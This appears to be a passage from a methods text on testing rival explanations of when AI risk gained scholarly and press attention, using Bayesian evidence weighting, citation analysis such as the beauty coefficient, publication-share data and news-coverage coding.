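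| Doubly decisive | Capability, proportional growth | 0.9 and 0.05 | 18 | 0.11 |

In Bennett's figures for a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence raises a researcher's confidence in an account from 40 to 73 per cent, while not finding it lowers that confidence only to 36 per cent.

Fairfield and Charman think the four names are unnecessary, because evidence differs in strength by degree, not by type. They prefer to measure its strength in decibels, as engineers measure sound, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 100 is 20 and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. They take this scale from I. J. Good, the mathematician who also warned of an intelligence explosion in 1965. They suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive, but Bennett's smoking gun is only 6, and even the doubly decisive test in the table is only about 13. The names are still useful for planning a search, since they show whether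 failing to find something would matter, but they make ordinary historical evidence sound stronger than it is.

Weak findings can add up to strong evidence. Seven findings with a ratio of 3 would pass 30 decibels, provided that each was still informative once the researcher knew the others. This condition is easy to break. Bengio described his change of mind in a statement, an essay and several interviews, but they all rely on one man's recollection, so a researcher who has read the first should learn little from the rest. Seven newspapers that reprint the same agency story also count as one finding.

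When researchers use testimony, Fairfield and Charman recommend that they treat the fact that someone made a statement as the evidence, without assuming that the statement is true. The probability that Bengio would write his essay might be 0.7 if he really did weigh Russell's argument in 2019 and reject it, and 0.4 if he mostly avoided the subject and supplied the reasons afterwards. The essay would then favour the first explanation by a ratio of less than 2. Any notes he made on the draft in 2019 would be much better evidence, because he would have written them before he had any change of mind to explain.

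Evidence that fits an account can still count against it if a rival account makes that evidence more likely. The capability account makes a rise in the number of articles on AI risk likely, with a probability of, say, 0.9. But the proportional-growth account makes it almost certain, at 0.99, because the number of articles on AI as a whole has risen. The rise therefore slightly favours proportional growth, although a supporter of the capability account might well present it as a success.

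### Why a flexible theory gains little

A flexible account that treats recognition as equally likely in each decade from the 1970s to the 2020s gives each of the six a probability of about 0.17. A more specific account, published beforehand, gives the 2010s a probability of 0.7 and each of the other five decades 0.06. If recognition comes in the 2010s, the odds shift towards the specific account by a factor of about 4 (0.7 divided by 0.17). If it comes in any other decade, they shift towards the flexible account by a factor of nearly 3.

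An account that picks out the 2010s once they are over deserves less credit than one that picked them out in advance. *The Bayesian foundations of iterative research in qualitative social science* (Fairfield and Charman, 2018) explains why with a card trick. A stranger at a party shuffles a pack, and you draw the six of spades. If the stranger is a magician who forces people to take that card, the draw was nearly certain, whereas an honest shuffle gave it a probability of 1 in 52. But before the draw, you had no reason to expect a magician to force the six of spades rather than any of the other 51 cards. The starting probability that the stranger is a magician must therefore be split equally among 52 hypotheses, one for each card, and this cancels the advantage of the one that fits your draw.

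The same penalty applies to choosing a decade. An account could name any of six decades, each equally arbitrary, so the version that names the 2010s starts at odds of 1 to 6 relative to the flexible account. Multiplying by 4.2, the more exact ratio, gives odds of 0.7 to 1. The 2010s version therefore ends up slightly less probable than the flexible account, even though it seems to fit the history far better.

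Fairfield and Charman distinguish an explanation that someone thought of late from one that is contrived. The capability account would be no worse if someone had first proposed it in 2023, because it names a single cause that people could have named at any time. An account in which recognition required Bostrom's book, praise from Elon Musk and a computer's victory at the board game Go, in that order, has many arbitrary parts, so it should start with very low odds whatever year someone proposed it.

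### Testing an outcome that everyone knows

Everyone who designs a test of these accounts already knows that AI risk did get attention, roughly when, and which books and systems came just before. This knowledge affects which windows and advances they list and what probabilities they assign. Someone asked today how likely Congress was to hold hearings after ChatGPT's release will find it hard to give a figure as low as they would have given in 2021.

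Fairfield and Charman argue that the strength of evidence depends on how probable it is under each explanation, not on when the researcher learned of it. Physicists devised quantum mechanics to explain facts they already knew, and those facts still support it. A researcher should therefore set aside the knowledge that something happened and ask how surprising it would have been if each account were true. Fairfield and Charman see little use in registering predictions for qualitative research, partly because nobody can foresee the details that matter. In their example, a prediction that cabinet records on a tax cut will mention Keynes's economic theory would count as correct even if the ministers mentioned it only to joke about it. A prediction that officials would mention runaway machines would have the same problem if they did so only in jokes about science fiction.

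The mathematics doesn't require written predictions, but without them the method depends on researchers being able to imagine not knowing what they know. It relies on other scholars to notice when an author has failed to do so. This is a fair safeguard for most subjects, since readers bring different knowledge and expectations. Here, however, readers and author all know that AI risk was eventually recognised, so readers are likely to find the same probabilities natural. Written predictions are therefore worth having as a guard against hindsight bias.

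Writing predictions before opening a new dataset works best when nobody can guess its contents from the general history, as with regional newspapers whose coverage nobody has counted. The researcher must also publish every prediction, because reporting only the four that came true out of twenty would make the explanation look better supported than it is. Fairfield and Charman warn that researchers who write down a prediction may look harder for evidence that confirms it, so someone else should do the search.

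It can also help to have coders judge how seriously each passage treats the danger without knowing when it was written. An assistant first removes dates, names and references to particular systems. Coders can often still recognise the period from old vocabulary, and removing too much can destroy the meaning. As a check, the coders can guess the decade of each passage. If they are right much more often than chance, they were not really working blind. Using a language model as the coder would be no better, because it was trained on text written after the outcome.

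Researchers can also hold back half of the newspapers while they develop their rules for classifying articles, then apply the rules unchanged to that half. This catches rules that fit accidental features of the newspapers used to develop them. It doesn't remove hindsight about events that affected every newspaper, and newspapers that share agency stories are not independent tests. Holding back all the newspapers from some countries is somewhat better.

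Future years provide the best data to hold back because nobody can know their results. A researcher could publish predictions in December 2026 about the share of AI papers that will concern AI risk in 2027 and 2028, including what should happen if progress in AI slows. The drawbacks are the wait and the fact that most of the audiences have already noticed AI risk. Future data can show what keeps attention high or makes it fall, but something different may have first drawn that attention.

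### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody measured the 0.6 and 0.2 in the textbook example. Doctors can use data from thousands of patients to estimate how often a test gives a false alarm, but there is only one history of AI risk. Bennett accepts that social scientists often have to begin with subjective guesses, and Fairfield and Charman concede a "substantial dose of arbitrariness". The problem grows as evidence accumulates because the ratios are multiplied together. If each of five ratios is twice as high as it should be, the combined result is 32 times too high.

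The usual reply is to report ranges. In the textbook example, suppose reasonable people would put the first probability anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The ratio then lies between 1.3 and 8, and even starting odds become a probability of reasoned dismissal between 57 and 89 per cent. If the starting odds can also vary, from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, the range widens to between 25 and 97 per cent. The textbook evidence would favour reasoned dismissal on any of these assumptions, but it would not settle which account is more probable. If the second probability could be as high as 0.5, it would also be uncertain which account the evidence favours.

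Ranges like these are often too wide for the evidence to decide between two accounts. But the numbers still let two people see whether they disagree about the starting odds or about one particular letter. They also expose overconfidence. Bennett calculates that anyone who moves from 40 to 95 per cent confidence in an explanation must think the evidence about 28 times as probable if the explanation is true as if it is false. A historian who writes that a letter "clearly shows" why experts ignored AI risk is making a similar judgement without giving readers a figure to dispute.

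### What each account predicts

Bold in the table marks a result that seems at least three times as probable under that account as under any of the other four. These judgements are rough, and anyone using the table should replace them with ranges. Several predictions are not in bold because we would expect them under other accounts too. For instance, journalists quote experts whatever the cause of their interest, and a few enthusiasts usually organise the first workshops in a new subject. The multiple streams framework has no firm prediction in two places because its testable version concerns governments. "Share" means the share of all AI papers or articles, and "listed" means the researcher published the list beforehand.

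| Account | Citations | News | Conference programmes | Archives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams framework | No firm prediction about scholars | **Share on AI risk rises after a change of government, without a new AI advance** | No firm prediction about researchers | **Officials accept the danger but drop it for lack of a workable measure or a sponsor** |
| Epistemic communities | Members of one network cite each other for years before outsiders cite them | Journalists quote listed experts before officials act | The same few people organise the first workshops | **Officials change their explanation of the danger after consulting listed experts** |
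| Capability account | **Share citing the warnings stays flat, then rises after listed advances** | Share on AI risk rises after listed advances | **Unconnected groups present work on AI risk soon after listed advances** | **People who change their minds name a particular AI system at the time** |
| Reasoned-dismissal account | Few citations, some of them critical | Articles pair the warnings with experts' rebuttals | **Talks and panels answer the warnings long before the share of papers rises** | **Experts who had read the warnings wrote down their objections at the time** |
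| Proportional-growth account | **Share citing the warnings stays constant** | **Share on AI risk stays constant while the number of articles rises** | **Share on AI risk stays constant while the number of papers rises** | More people discuss the danger, but no more seriously than before |

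## Counting citations and publications

The capability account predicts that the share of AI papers citing the early warnings will rise after major advances, while the proportional-growth account predicts that this share will stay constant. The total number of citations rises in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish between the two accounts.

### From a database to a yearly share

A researcher can count the papers that cite one warning, or all the papers on a subject. The procedure is nearly the same:

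1. **Choose a database.** Web of Science and Scopus are commercial indexes of scholarly work, OpenAlex is a free index of similar scope, and Google Scholar covers more but with uneven quality. The choice can change the result. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, ranked papers by how late and how suddenly their citations arrived. A 1939 physics paper came third out of 22 million in Web of Science, but was not among the top papers in a database limited to American physics journals. Most of its citations probably came from other fields.

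2. **Build the search terms.** CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, started with keywords from an existing bibliography and ran them in Scopus. If Scopus held a publication from the bibliography but the search had missed it, the centre added a keyword to catch it, unless no suitable keyword was specific enough. This checks for missing papers. A researcher also has to check for irrelevant ones, because a search whose results are 90 per cent relevant may still miss most of the literature.

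3. **Count by year.** Use the year in which the citing paper appeared, and remove duplicates.

4. **Divide by the size of the field.** A convenient unit is citations per 10,000 AI papers published that year, with both figures from the same database.

5. **Read a sample of the citing papers.** If 30 out of 100 randomly chosen papers use the warning's argument, the true figure is probably between 21 and 39 per cent.

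Reading the citing papers matters because the reason for citing a work can change. Ke and colleagues compared the titles of papers that cited a 1955 article in which Eugene Garfield proposed an index of scientific citations. After 2000 the main new theme was the "impact factor", a measure of journals' influence that Garfield had described in later articles, which drew new attention to the 1955 one.

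### The beauty coefficient

Information scientists call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts few citations for years and then a great many. Most earlier definitions relied on arbitrary limits, such as a minimum of 250 citations. Ke and colleagues proposed a measure without such limits, the beauty coefficient (B), which compares a paper's actual citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year:

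L(t) = c(0) + [c(m) − c(0)] × t / m

B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = m, of [L(t) − c(t)] / max{1, c(t)}

In these formulas, c(t) is the number of citations in year t after publication, m is the year with the most citations, and L(t) is the height of the line in year t. The divisor is the year's citations or 1, whichever is larger. The coefficient is large when a paper gets few or no citations for many years before a high peak, and zero when its citations grow steadily along the line.

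Suppose a paper receives no citations in years 0 to 9 and then 20 in year ten. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gap grows from 2 in year one to 18 in year nine. The divisor is 1 in each of those years, so the coefficient is the sum of the gaps, which is 90. If the paper instead receives two citations a year from year one to year nine, with the same peak, the coefficient falls to 36. In year five, for example, the line stands at 10, the gap is 8 and the divisor is 2, so that year adds 4 to the total instead of 10.

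Ke and colleagues also date a paper's "awakening" to the year in which its citations lie farthest from the line. In both examples this is year nine, just before the jump. A researcher could compare these dates with a list of AI advances or policy windows made beforehand.

Long delays are fairly common in science. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, with no natural gap. They date the awakening of Albert Einstein's 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, on whether quantum mechanics is complete, to 1994. Its beauty coefficient is 2,258, the fourteenth highest they found. A famous author and an important argument therefore don't guarantee early attention, even when the subject is hardly political. Several decades of silence after Good's article would not by itself call for a special theory about AI risk.

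The coefficient measures a delay but doesn't explain it. Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2020), in *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective*, list causes that other scholars have suggested, including too little promotion, conflict with existing theory, the author's low standing and institutional conservatism. Too little promotion resembles the lack of a policy entrepreneur, while conflict with existing theory resembles reasoned dismissal, but both could produce the same citation curve.

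### How growth can look like an awakening

Suppose the share of a field's papers that cite an article never changes, and the field doubles in size every 5 years. The article receives 1 citation in year 0, 2 in year 5, 4 in year 10 and 16 in year 20. If growth is smooth, the beauty coefficient after 20 years is about 16.5. The formula puts the awakening in year 12, although neither the share of papers citing the article nor the field's growth rate changed that year.

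The problem gets worse as an article ages. If the same growth continues for 40 years, the article receives 256 citations in the last year and its coefficient is about 290. Among 22 million papers in Web of Science, a coefficient of 33 was enough for the top 1 per cent and 318 for the top 1,000, so an article in which interest had never changed would come close to the top 1,000.

Growth doesn't have this effect on a typical paper, whose share of citations falls as newer papers compete for them. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, while keeping their dates in order, the highest coefficient was only 30. An article that keeps its share for decades is doing unusually well. But on the proportional-growth account, the early warnings did keep their share, so a high coefficient is no evidence against that account.

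Using citations per 10,000 papers instead of raw citations fixes this, because a constant share then gives a coefficient of zero. The unit can change the coefficient because the divisor never falls below 1, so the researcher has to choose the unit beforehand. Multiplying every figure in the two earlier examples by ten raises the first coefficient from 90 to 900 but leaves the second at 36.

### Who cited Good and Wiener

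No one appears to have published yearly citation counts for Good's 1965 article or Wiener's 1960 one. The nearest substitute for Good is a list of works citing his article on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. Fifty entries from the list represent 49 works, since one article appears twice. One chapter is dated 2012 but comes from a conference held in 2017 and belongs under 2018.

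Only one of the 49 works appeared before 2000. Good wrote it himself, in 1975, and it is about how to weigh hypotheses rather than the future of machines. Another has no publication date yet. The table divides the remaining 47 by period. Its last column shows how they would be distributed if the literature had doubled every five years and a constant share of it had cited Good.

| Period | Works citing Good | Expected with a constant share |
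|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1995–1999 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2000–2004 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2005–2009 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 2010–2014 | 13 | 5.9 |
| 2015–2019 | 17 | 11.8 |
| 2020–2024 | 13 | 23.7 |

Proportional growth explains the years with few or no citations surprisingly well. It predicts only about one citation in the 1990s, with about a one-in-three chance of none. It does worse from 2010 to 2014, when more than twice as many works cited Good as it predicts. The list shows fewer citations than predicted after 2020, but this may only be because it is incomplete for recent years. The predictions also depend on an assumed doubling time, and the archive probably holds fewer old papers than new ones, which would leave few or no citations before 2000 whatever scholars had thought of Good.

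Who wrote these works is more informative than how many there were. Bostrom wrote three of the four works from 2000 to 2009. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published a long analysis of the intelligence explosion in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, crediting Good with the basic argument. Four of the eight works from 2012 appeared in the same journal, which had invited responses to Chalmers. In one of them, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter described Chalmers's article as the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal.

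This sequence fits the epistemic communities theory, which predicts that members of a network will cite an idea for years before outsiders do. The support is weak because most new subjects begin with a few enthusiasts. The sequence is also slight evidence against the capability account, at least for philosophers, since Chalmers wrote before deep learning's striking results of 2012. But the list is mostly philosophy, so it provides little evidence about AI researchers.

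Based on these 49 citing works alone, Good's article has a beauty coefficient of about 173, although only eight of them appeared in its most-cited year. Nearly all of that score comes from the long period when the article received few or no citations. Reporting the coefficient without the yearly counts would give a very misleading impression of how popular the article had become.

#### Using an argument or honouring an ancestor

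Citations to an old warning fall into at least four groups:

- **Use.** The paper relies on the argument or develops it, as Chalmers and Hutter did.
- **Criticism.** The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the growth assumptions behind a rapid intelligence explosion are implausible.
- **Ancestry.** The paper mentions Good as an early source and would lose nothing from its reasoning if the reference disappeared. Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanist thought is a likely example.
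- **Other.** The list includes a paper on genetic drift and another on the evolution of rodents. These may be passing mentions, or errors by the software that matches references.

Titles and abstracts allow only a first guess at why a paper cites an earlier work. Coders need to find the sentence containing the citation and decide what the citation contributes to it. A bracket that lists Turing, Good and Vinge together after a general remark usually just acknowledges them as predecessors. A misprint that recurs in several reference lists suggests that authors copied the reference, perhaps without opening the article. Such errors are easy to find, since even PhilArchive's record misspells the name of an editor of the volume containing Good's article.

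Counting only the citations that use a warning's argument can reverse a conclusion drawn from all its citations. Suppose a warning received 5 citations in the 1990s, 4 of which used its argument, and 100 in the 2020s, 20 of which did. If the field grew eightfold in between, the share of papers citing the warning rose to two and a half times its earlier level, but the share using its argument fell by more than a third.

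#### Building the missing series

The researcher should also count citations to Good's writings from 1959 and 1970. The 1970 paper seems not to have been cited for its remarks on superintelligent machines until 2012, though it had been briefly famous for revealing some of his secret wartime work with Turing.

To find citations of Wiener's article in *Science*, a researcher can search Web of Science for references to volume 131, page 1355, including misspelled and incomplete ones. The search should also cover *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener's 1964 book on the same dangers, because later authors may have cited it instead. OpenAlex and Google Scholar can supply citations that Web of Science lacks. Coders should classify the refutation that *Science* printed in 1960 as criticism.

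Both series need a comparison group, such as the other articles in the same issue of *Science* and the other chapters in Good's volume. If those also have almost no recorded citations before 1990, the database may be missing citations from that period. If they have many, scholars did neglect the warning.

### Whether research on AI safety outgrew AI

There is far more evidence on the number of papers about "AI safety", a label that covers much more than AI risk. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers published from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, including ethics, fairness, privacy and value alignment (giving AI systems goals that match people's). They adjusted their search terms until about 90 per cent of sampled results were relevant. They found that the number of papers rose significantly from 2015 on, mainly because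 of work on explaining AI systems' decisions. There was much less work on topics closer to AI risk, such as whether people can safely interrupt a system.

A later review with a stricter method found a similar date. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases in November 2023 for AI papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". They found 2,666 papers, plus 117 more by following references from 11 influential ones. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383. The number per year had grown since 2016. They assumed this was partly because of deep learning.

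These 383 papers are poor evidence about AI risk. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noisy or unusual data, which is an ordinary reliability problem. The smallest was "undesirable behavior". Its leading examples were about machines that accept correction and machines that can modify their own code, both central to the fear of losing control.

This growth is also consistent with the proportional-growth account, because AI research as a whole was expanding quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports 2,445 papers at five major conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, an eightfold increase. A rising number of safety papers is therefore almost no evidence about whether researchers had become more worried.

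#### From counts to shares

According to *The state of global AI research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, articles on AI safety increased by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022, while all AI articles increased by 121 per cent. Safety's share of AI articles therefore rose to about 1.9 times its 2017 level. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, only about 2 per cent of AI research.

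ETO deliberately defines AI safety research very broadly. The themes in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include fairness, gender bias and the intentional corruption of training data. Under such a definition, ETO's *AI safety* reports that the number of articles with American authors grew by 66 per cent from 2019 to 2024, and the number with Chinese authors by 365 per cent. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports growth of 72 per cent in computer science publications worldwide over the same years. On this rough comparison, broadly defined safety research in the United States may only have kept pace with computer science as a whole.

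Two studies of leading conferences found much larger changes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Research on AI ethics grew slowly at the same venues, so a general rise in concern about AI's effects can't explain the increase in safety papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three major conferences from 2019 to 2026. Safety's share rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent.

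The table also includes Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which covers safety and ethics combined. Its share is a rough estimate based on comparing their totals with the growth of the five conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied, which are not quite the same venues.

| Study | What it counted | Papers rose | Share rose |
|---|---|---|---|
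| ETO, 2017–2022 | Safety, very broadly defined | 4.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2020–2024 | Safety and ethics at 12 conferences | 3.7 times | About 1.6 times |
| *Whose Safety?*, 2020–2025 | Safety at leading conferences | 38 times | 13 times |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 2019–2026 | Safety at three conferences | Not given | About 25 times |

The share rose in every study, which should not happen if the proportional-growth account is right. Classification errors probably don't explain the rise in the third row. If the true share had stayed at 0.5 per cent, more than nine in ten of the papers labelled as safety research in 2025 would have to be mislabelled. The proportional-growth account is therefore hard to defend for AI researchers since 2020, unless nearly all the growth came from safety papers unrelated to AI risk. It could still be right for earlier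 decades, for which nobody has measured the share.

The conference figures are also evidence of when AI researchers recognised the risk. If at least about one in six of the safety papers that *Whose Safety?* counted for 2025 was mainly about AI risk, the share of such papers reached the example threshold of 1 per cent that year. Reading a few hundred of them would show whether it did, and doing the same for 2023 and 2024 would show whether the three-year requirement was met.

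#### Why the share rose

A rising share of safety papers doesn't show that researchers had become more worried. Khanbayov and Kurban found that topics in AI often stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years. Papers on language models grew from fewer than 340 a year up to 2022 to 3,720 in 2025, and from under 4 per cent to about 19 per cent of all papers at the five conferences. Many safety papers study language models, so some of the growth in safety papers may have come from the growth in language model research.

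That result would fit the capability account. The share of language-model papers that concern AI risk would help test that account. If the share stayed constant from 2022 to 2025, researchers had new systems to study but were no more inclined than before to study their dangers. If it rose, something besides the number of language-model papers, such as funding, an expert network or alarming results, affected the amount of work on AI risk.

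Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict surges. They set their criteria using data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on surges between 2023 and 2025. The criteria identified 63 per cent of the surges, but only 27 per cent of the topics they flagged surged, compared with 13.5 per cent of all topics. Publication data can give some early warning, but explaining the rise of AI safety as inevitable assumes more predictability than this method achieved.

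#### Research on global catastrophes

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) studied a subject closer to AI risk in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, though they also covered other disasters. They searched OpenAlex in July 2024 for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. The number published each year grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. More of the papers were about AI than about any other danger, with climate change close behind.

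A fifteenfold increase in 13 years means that the literature on catastrophes doubled about every 3.3 years. The five AI conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied doubled about every 2.6 years between 2017 and 2025, although the comparison is loose because the periods differ. The literature on catastrophes may have gained a larger share of all science without growing relative to AI research, so a researcher should choose the denominator before looking at the results.

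The number of documents dipped in 2020, although output on pandemics rose. Jehn and colleagues suggest that some researchers switched from other dangers to COVID-19. If so, a crisis can draw attention away from other dangers even among people who specialise in catastrophes.

### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship can show whether AI safety researchers form a network of their own, as the epistemic communities theory requires. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to select papers, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, 45 per cent matched only safety keywords, 46 per cent matched only ethics keywords, and the rest matched both.

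Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. About 83 per cent of the links joined people on the same side of the divide. Five per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two sides. When they shuffled the labels or rewired the links at random, the separation was significantly weaker.

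Part of that 83 per cent comes from the method. Each author's label depends on the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a safety paper together both become more likely to count as safety researchers. Shuffling labels at random doesn't remove this effect. A better test would label people by their earlier papers and then check who they wrote with later.

Even so, the study makes it fairly likely that safety researchers had their own network by the early 2020s. It can't show whether they shared Haas's four elements, since people can write together without a common policy aim. It also can't supply a membership list for testing American policy in 2023, because the cut-off for that list was the end of 2017. Conference records go back much further, so a researcher could repeat the analysis for 2010 to 2017, but the keywords would need to change, and the analysis would still miss people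 who published mainly outside conferences.

### What the databases miss

Citation databases have their weakest coverage in the period when the delay began. Many hold incomplete reference lists for older papers, and they cover conference proceedings and book chapters less well than journals. Scopus, for instance, opened in 2004 with references going back only to 1996, and later extended them to 1970. Good's article was a chapter in an annual volume, whereas Wiener's was in *Science*, so a database might show more early citations for Wiener's even if scholars had cited both equally often. For the years before 1990, a researcher should also search the reference lists of the main AI textbooks, journals and conference volumes by hand.

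Keyword searches can also make a subject look neglected when people were writing about it in other terms. A search for "AI safety" misses Good's "ultraintelligent machine" and Wiener's "automation". Jehn and colleagues trace "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by Bostrom and "global catastrophic risk" to a 2008 book, so a search for those phrases will find little from before those dates. Searches can return unrelated work too, because "existential risk" has other meanings, for instance in medicine. Jehn and colleagues had to discard whole groups of irrelevant documents.

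Searching with a separate word list for each decade, drawn from texts of that decade, would help. Two teams can also search independently and use the overlap to estimate how many papers both have missed. If one finds 60 relevant papers, the other finds 50 and 30 appear in both sets, the total is probably about 100 (60 × 50 / 30). The teams have found 80 between them, so about 20 remain. If both rely on the same obvious words, their searches are not independent and the number of missing papers is higher than this estimate.

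The largest gap is in writing that never went through a journal or conference. Juric and colleagues observed that a considerable amount of interesting work on AI safety appeared only in blogs and their comments. They also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had decided not to publish most of its research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, as well as most preprints (papers released before review).

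In their next study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026) could find no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they added papers from the websites of 35 research groups and from individual researchers. The collection grew from 383 papers to 1,780. Some of the additions were published after the first search, but the increase is too large to treat a database search as a full record. They still left out blog posts, which usually lack the details needed for cataloguing.

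Informal sources also record rediscoveries. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* quotes Wiener's war-game example, and its author is struck by how closely parts of Wiener's article match the forum's discussions of AI risk. This is good evidence that members had developed similar ideas without all of them having read Wiener. A researcher who relied on citation indexes would miss the post, since they don't include it.

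Forum posts have dates and named or pseudonymous authors, so researchers can count them too. Posts should be kept as a separate series, because a post by someone already worried about AI risk doesn't show that AI researchers had recognised it. Without that series, a network whose members argued mainly on mailing lists and forums will seem to begin when they first submit papers to conferences. Researchers could then mistake a change in where people published for a change in how many were concerned.

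## Measuring news coverage

The share of AI papers about safety has risen since 2020, so the proportional-growth account looks weak for AI researchers. It could still hold for the press. Testing it there requires counting the news articles that raise concerns about AI risk each year and deciding what to divide those counts by.

### Building a news series

The set of newspapers has to stay the same from year to year, so one paper with a full archive is a better source than hundreds of websites. Websites also lose articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found 178,172 relevant links in six countries but could retrieve the text of only 31,252, because the rest were no longer available or were behind paywalls. Older links are more likely to be dead, so a long series built from web links could show coverage growing when it had not.

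Search terms need checking for second meanings. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, matched "AI" only in capitals, to avoid the surname Ai and web addresses ending in ".ai", and left out "LLM", which can also mean a Master of Laws degree. For the 1950s and 1960s, the list would also need phrases such as "electronic brain" and "thinking machine". Even good terms return many articles that mention AI only in passing. *Setting the AI Agenda* found 318 Swedish opinion articles that mentioned AI and, after a full reading, kept the 74 that were really about it.

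Someone then has to label each article. Two measures of accuracy are precision, the share of labelled articles that fit the label, and recall, the share of fitting articles that receive it. Language models can label far more text than people can, but their accuracy depends heavily on the categories. When Allaham and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o seven broad categories of risk, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. It scored 0.60 when choosing among 31 narrower categories in Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. The Swedish team tried a different model and found its judgements of risk unreliable. Anyone who uses a model should therefore compare its labels with those of human coders on AI risk specifically, and separately for each decade, because a model that labels articles from 2023 accurately may mislabel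 those from 1963.

If coders labelled articles only for AI risk, the data could test only the proportional-growth account. To test the other accounts, coders should also record whether each article names a recent AI system, quotes an expert from a list drawn up beforehand, or gives a reason for rejecting the warning.

### All articles or all AI articles

Suppose a newspaper prints 50,000 articles a year. In one year, 200 of them are about AI and 10 of those raise concerns about AI risk. Ten years later, 2,000 are about AI and 60 of those raise such concerns. Coverage of AI risk has risen sixfold as a share of all articles, from 0.02 to 0.12 per cent, but has fallen from 5 to 3 per cent of articles about AI.

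Both figures are correct. The share of all articles shows how often an ordinary reader came across AI risk, which matters for the "national mood" in Kingdon's framework. The share of AI articles shows whether journalists who wrote about AI became more likely to mention the risk, and only this second share can test the proportional-growth account.

Counting articles that mention both AI and risk can overstate how much coverage of AI risk has grown. Shen searched 387,051 articles that *The Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025 and counted those with at least one AI term and at least one of 139 words for risk or uncertainty. Their share of all articles rose 25-fold, from 0.31 to 7.70 per cent. Nearly all of that increase could have come from the growth of AI coverage, since a long business article about AI will often contain "risk" or "fear" somewhere.

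When Shen read samples of the articles, she found some in which the AI and the risk were separate subjects. Others were about AI risk, including one on a pioneer's continuing worry about human extinction. But when she matched the main topics to a standard list of AI dangers, none fit the category for the safety and failures of AI systems. The 25-fold rise is therefore good evidence that AI became a major business story, but we can infer very little from it about fear of losing control of AI.

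### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, used both denominators. They collected the more than 3 million articles that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They labelled paragraphs because whole articles would have taken too long and single sentences often leave out what a word like "its" refers to.

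Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each paragraph. They rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it sounded, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One concern was loss of control, which the instructions illustrated with *Ex Machina* and Skynet, the rogue computer in the *Terminator* films.

The workers often disagreed about specific concerns, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many workers had to assign a label for it to count. They tested the possible thresholds on one concern, military uses of AI, by reading every paragraph that at least one worker had marked as mentioning it.

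| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.18 |

They settled on one vote because many concerns were too rare for them to accept losing 41 per cent of the examples. The perfect recall in the first row was guaranteed because they never checked the paragraphs that no worker had marked, so it doesn't show that one vote catches every example. They did not repeat the check for loss of control, which is a vaguer idea than military use and probably harder to label.

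AI's share of all articles fell after 1987, when interest and investment in the field collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study.

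That last result rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 500 AI articles in the 1980s expressed the fear, and 90 of 1,500 did in the final years. The share would have tripled, from 2 to 6 per cent, but chance alone would leave the true increase anywhere between about 1.6 and 5.8 times. Such data would be fairly good evidence of a rise but would leave its size uncertain.

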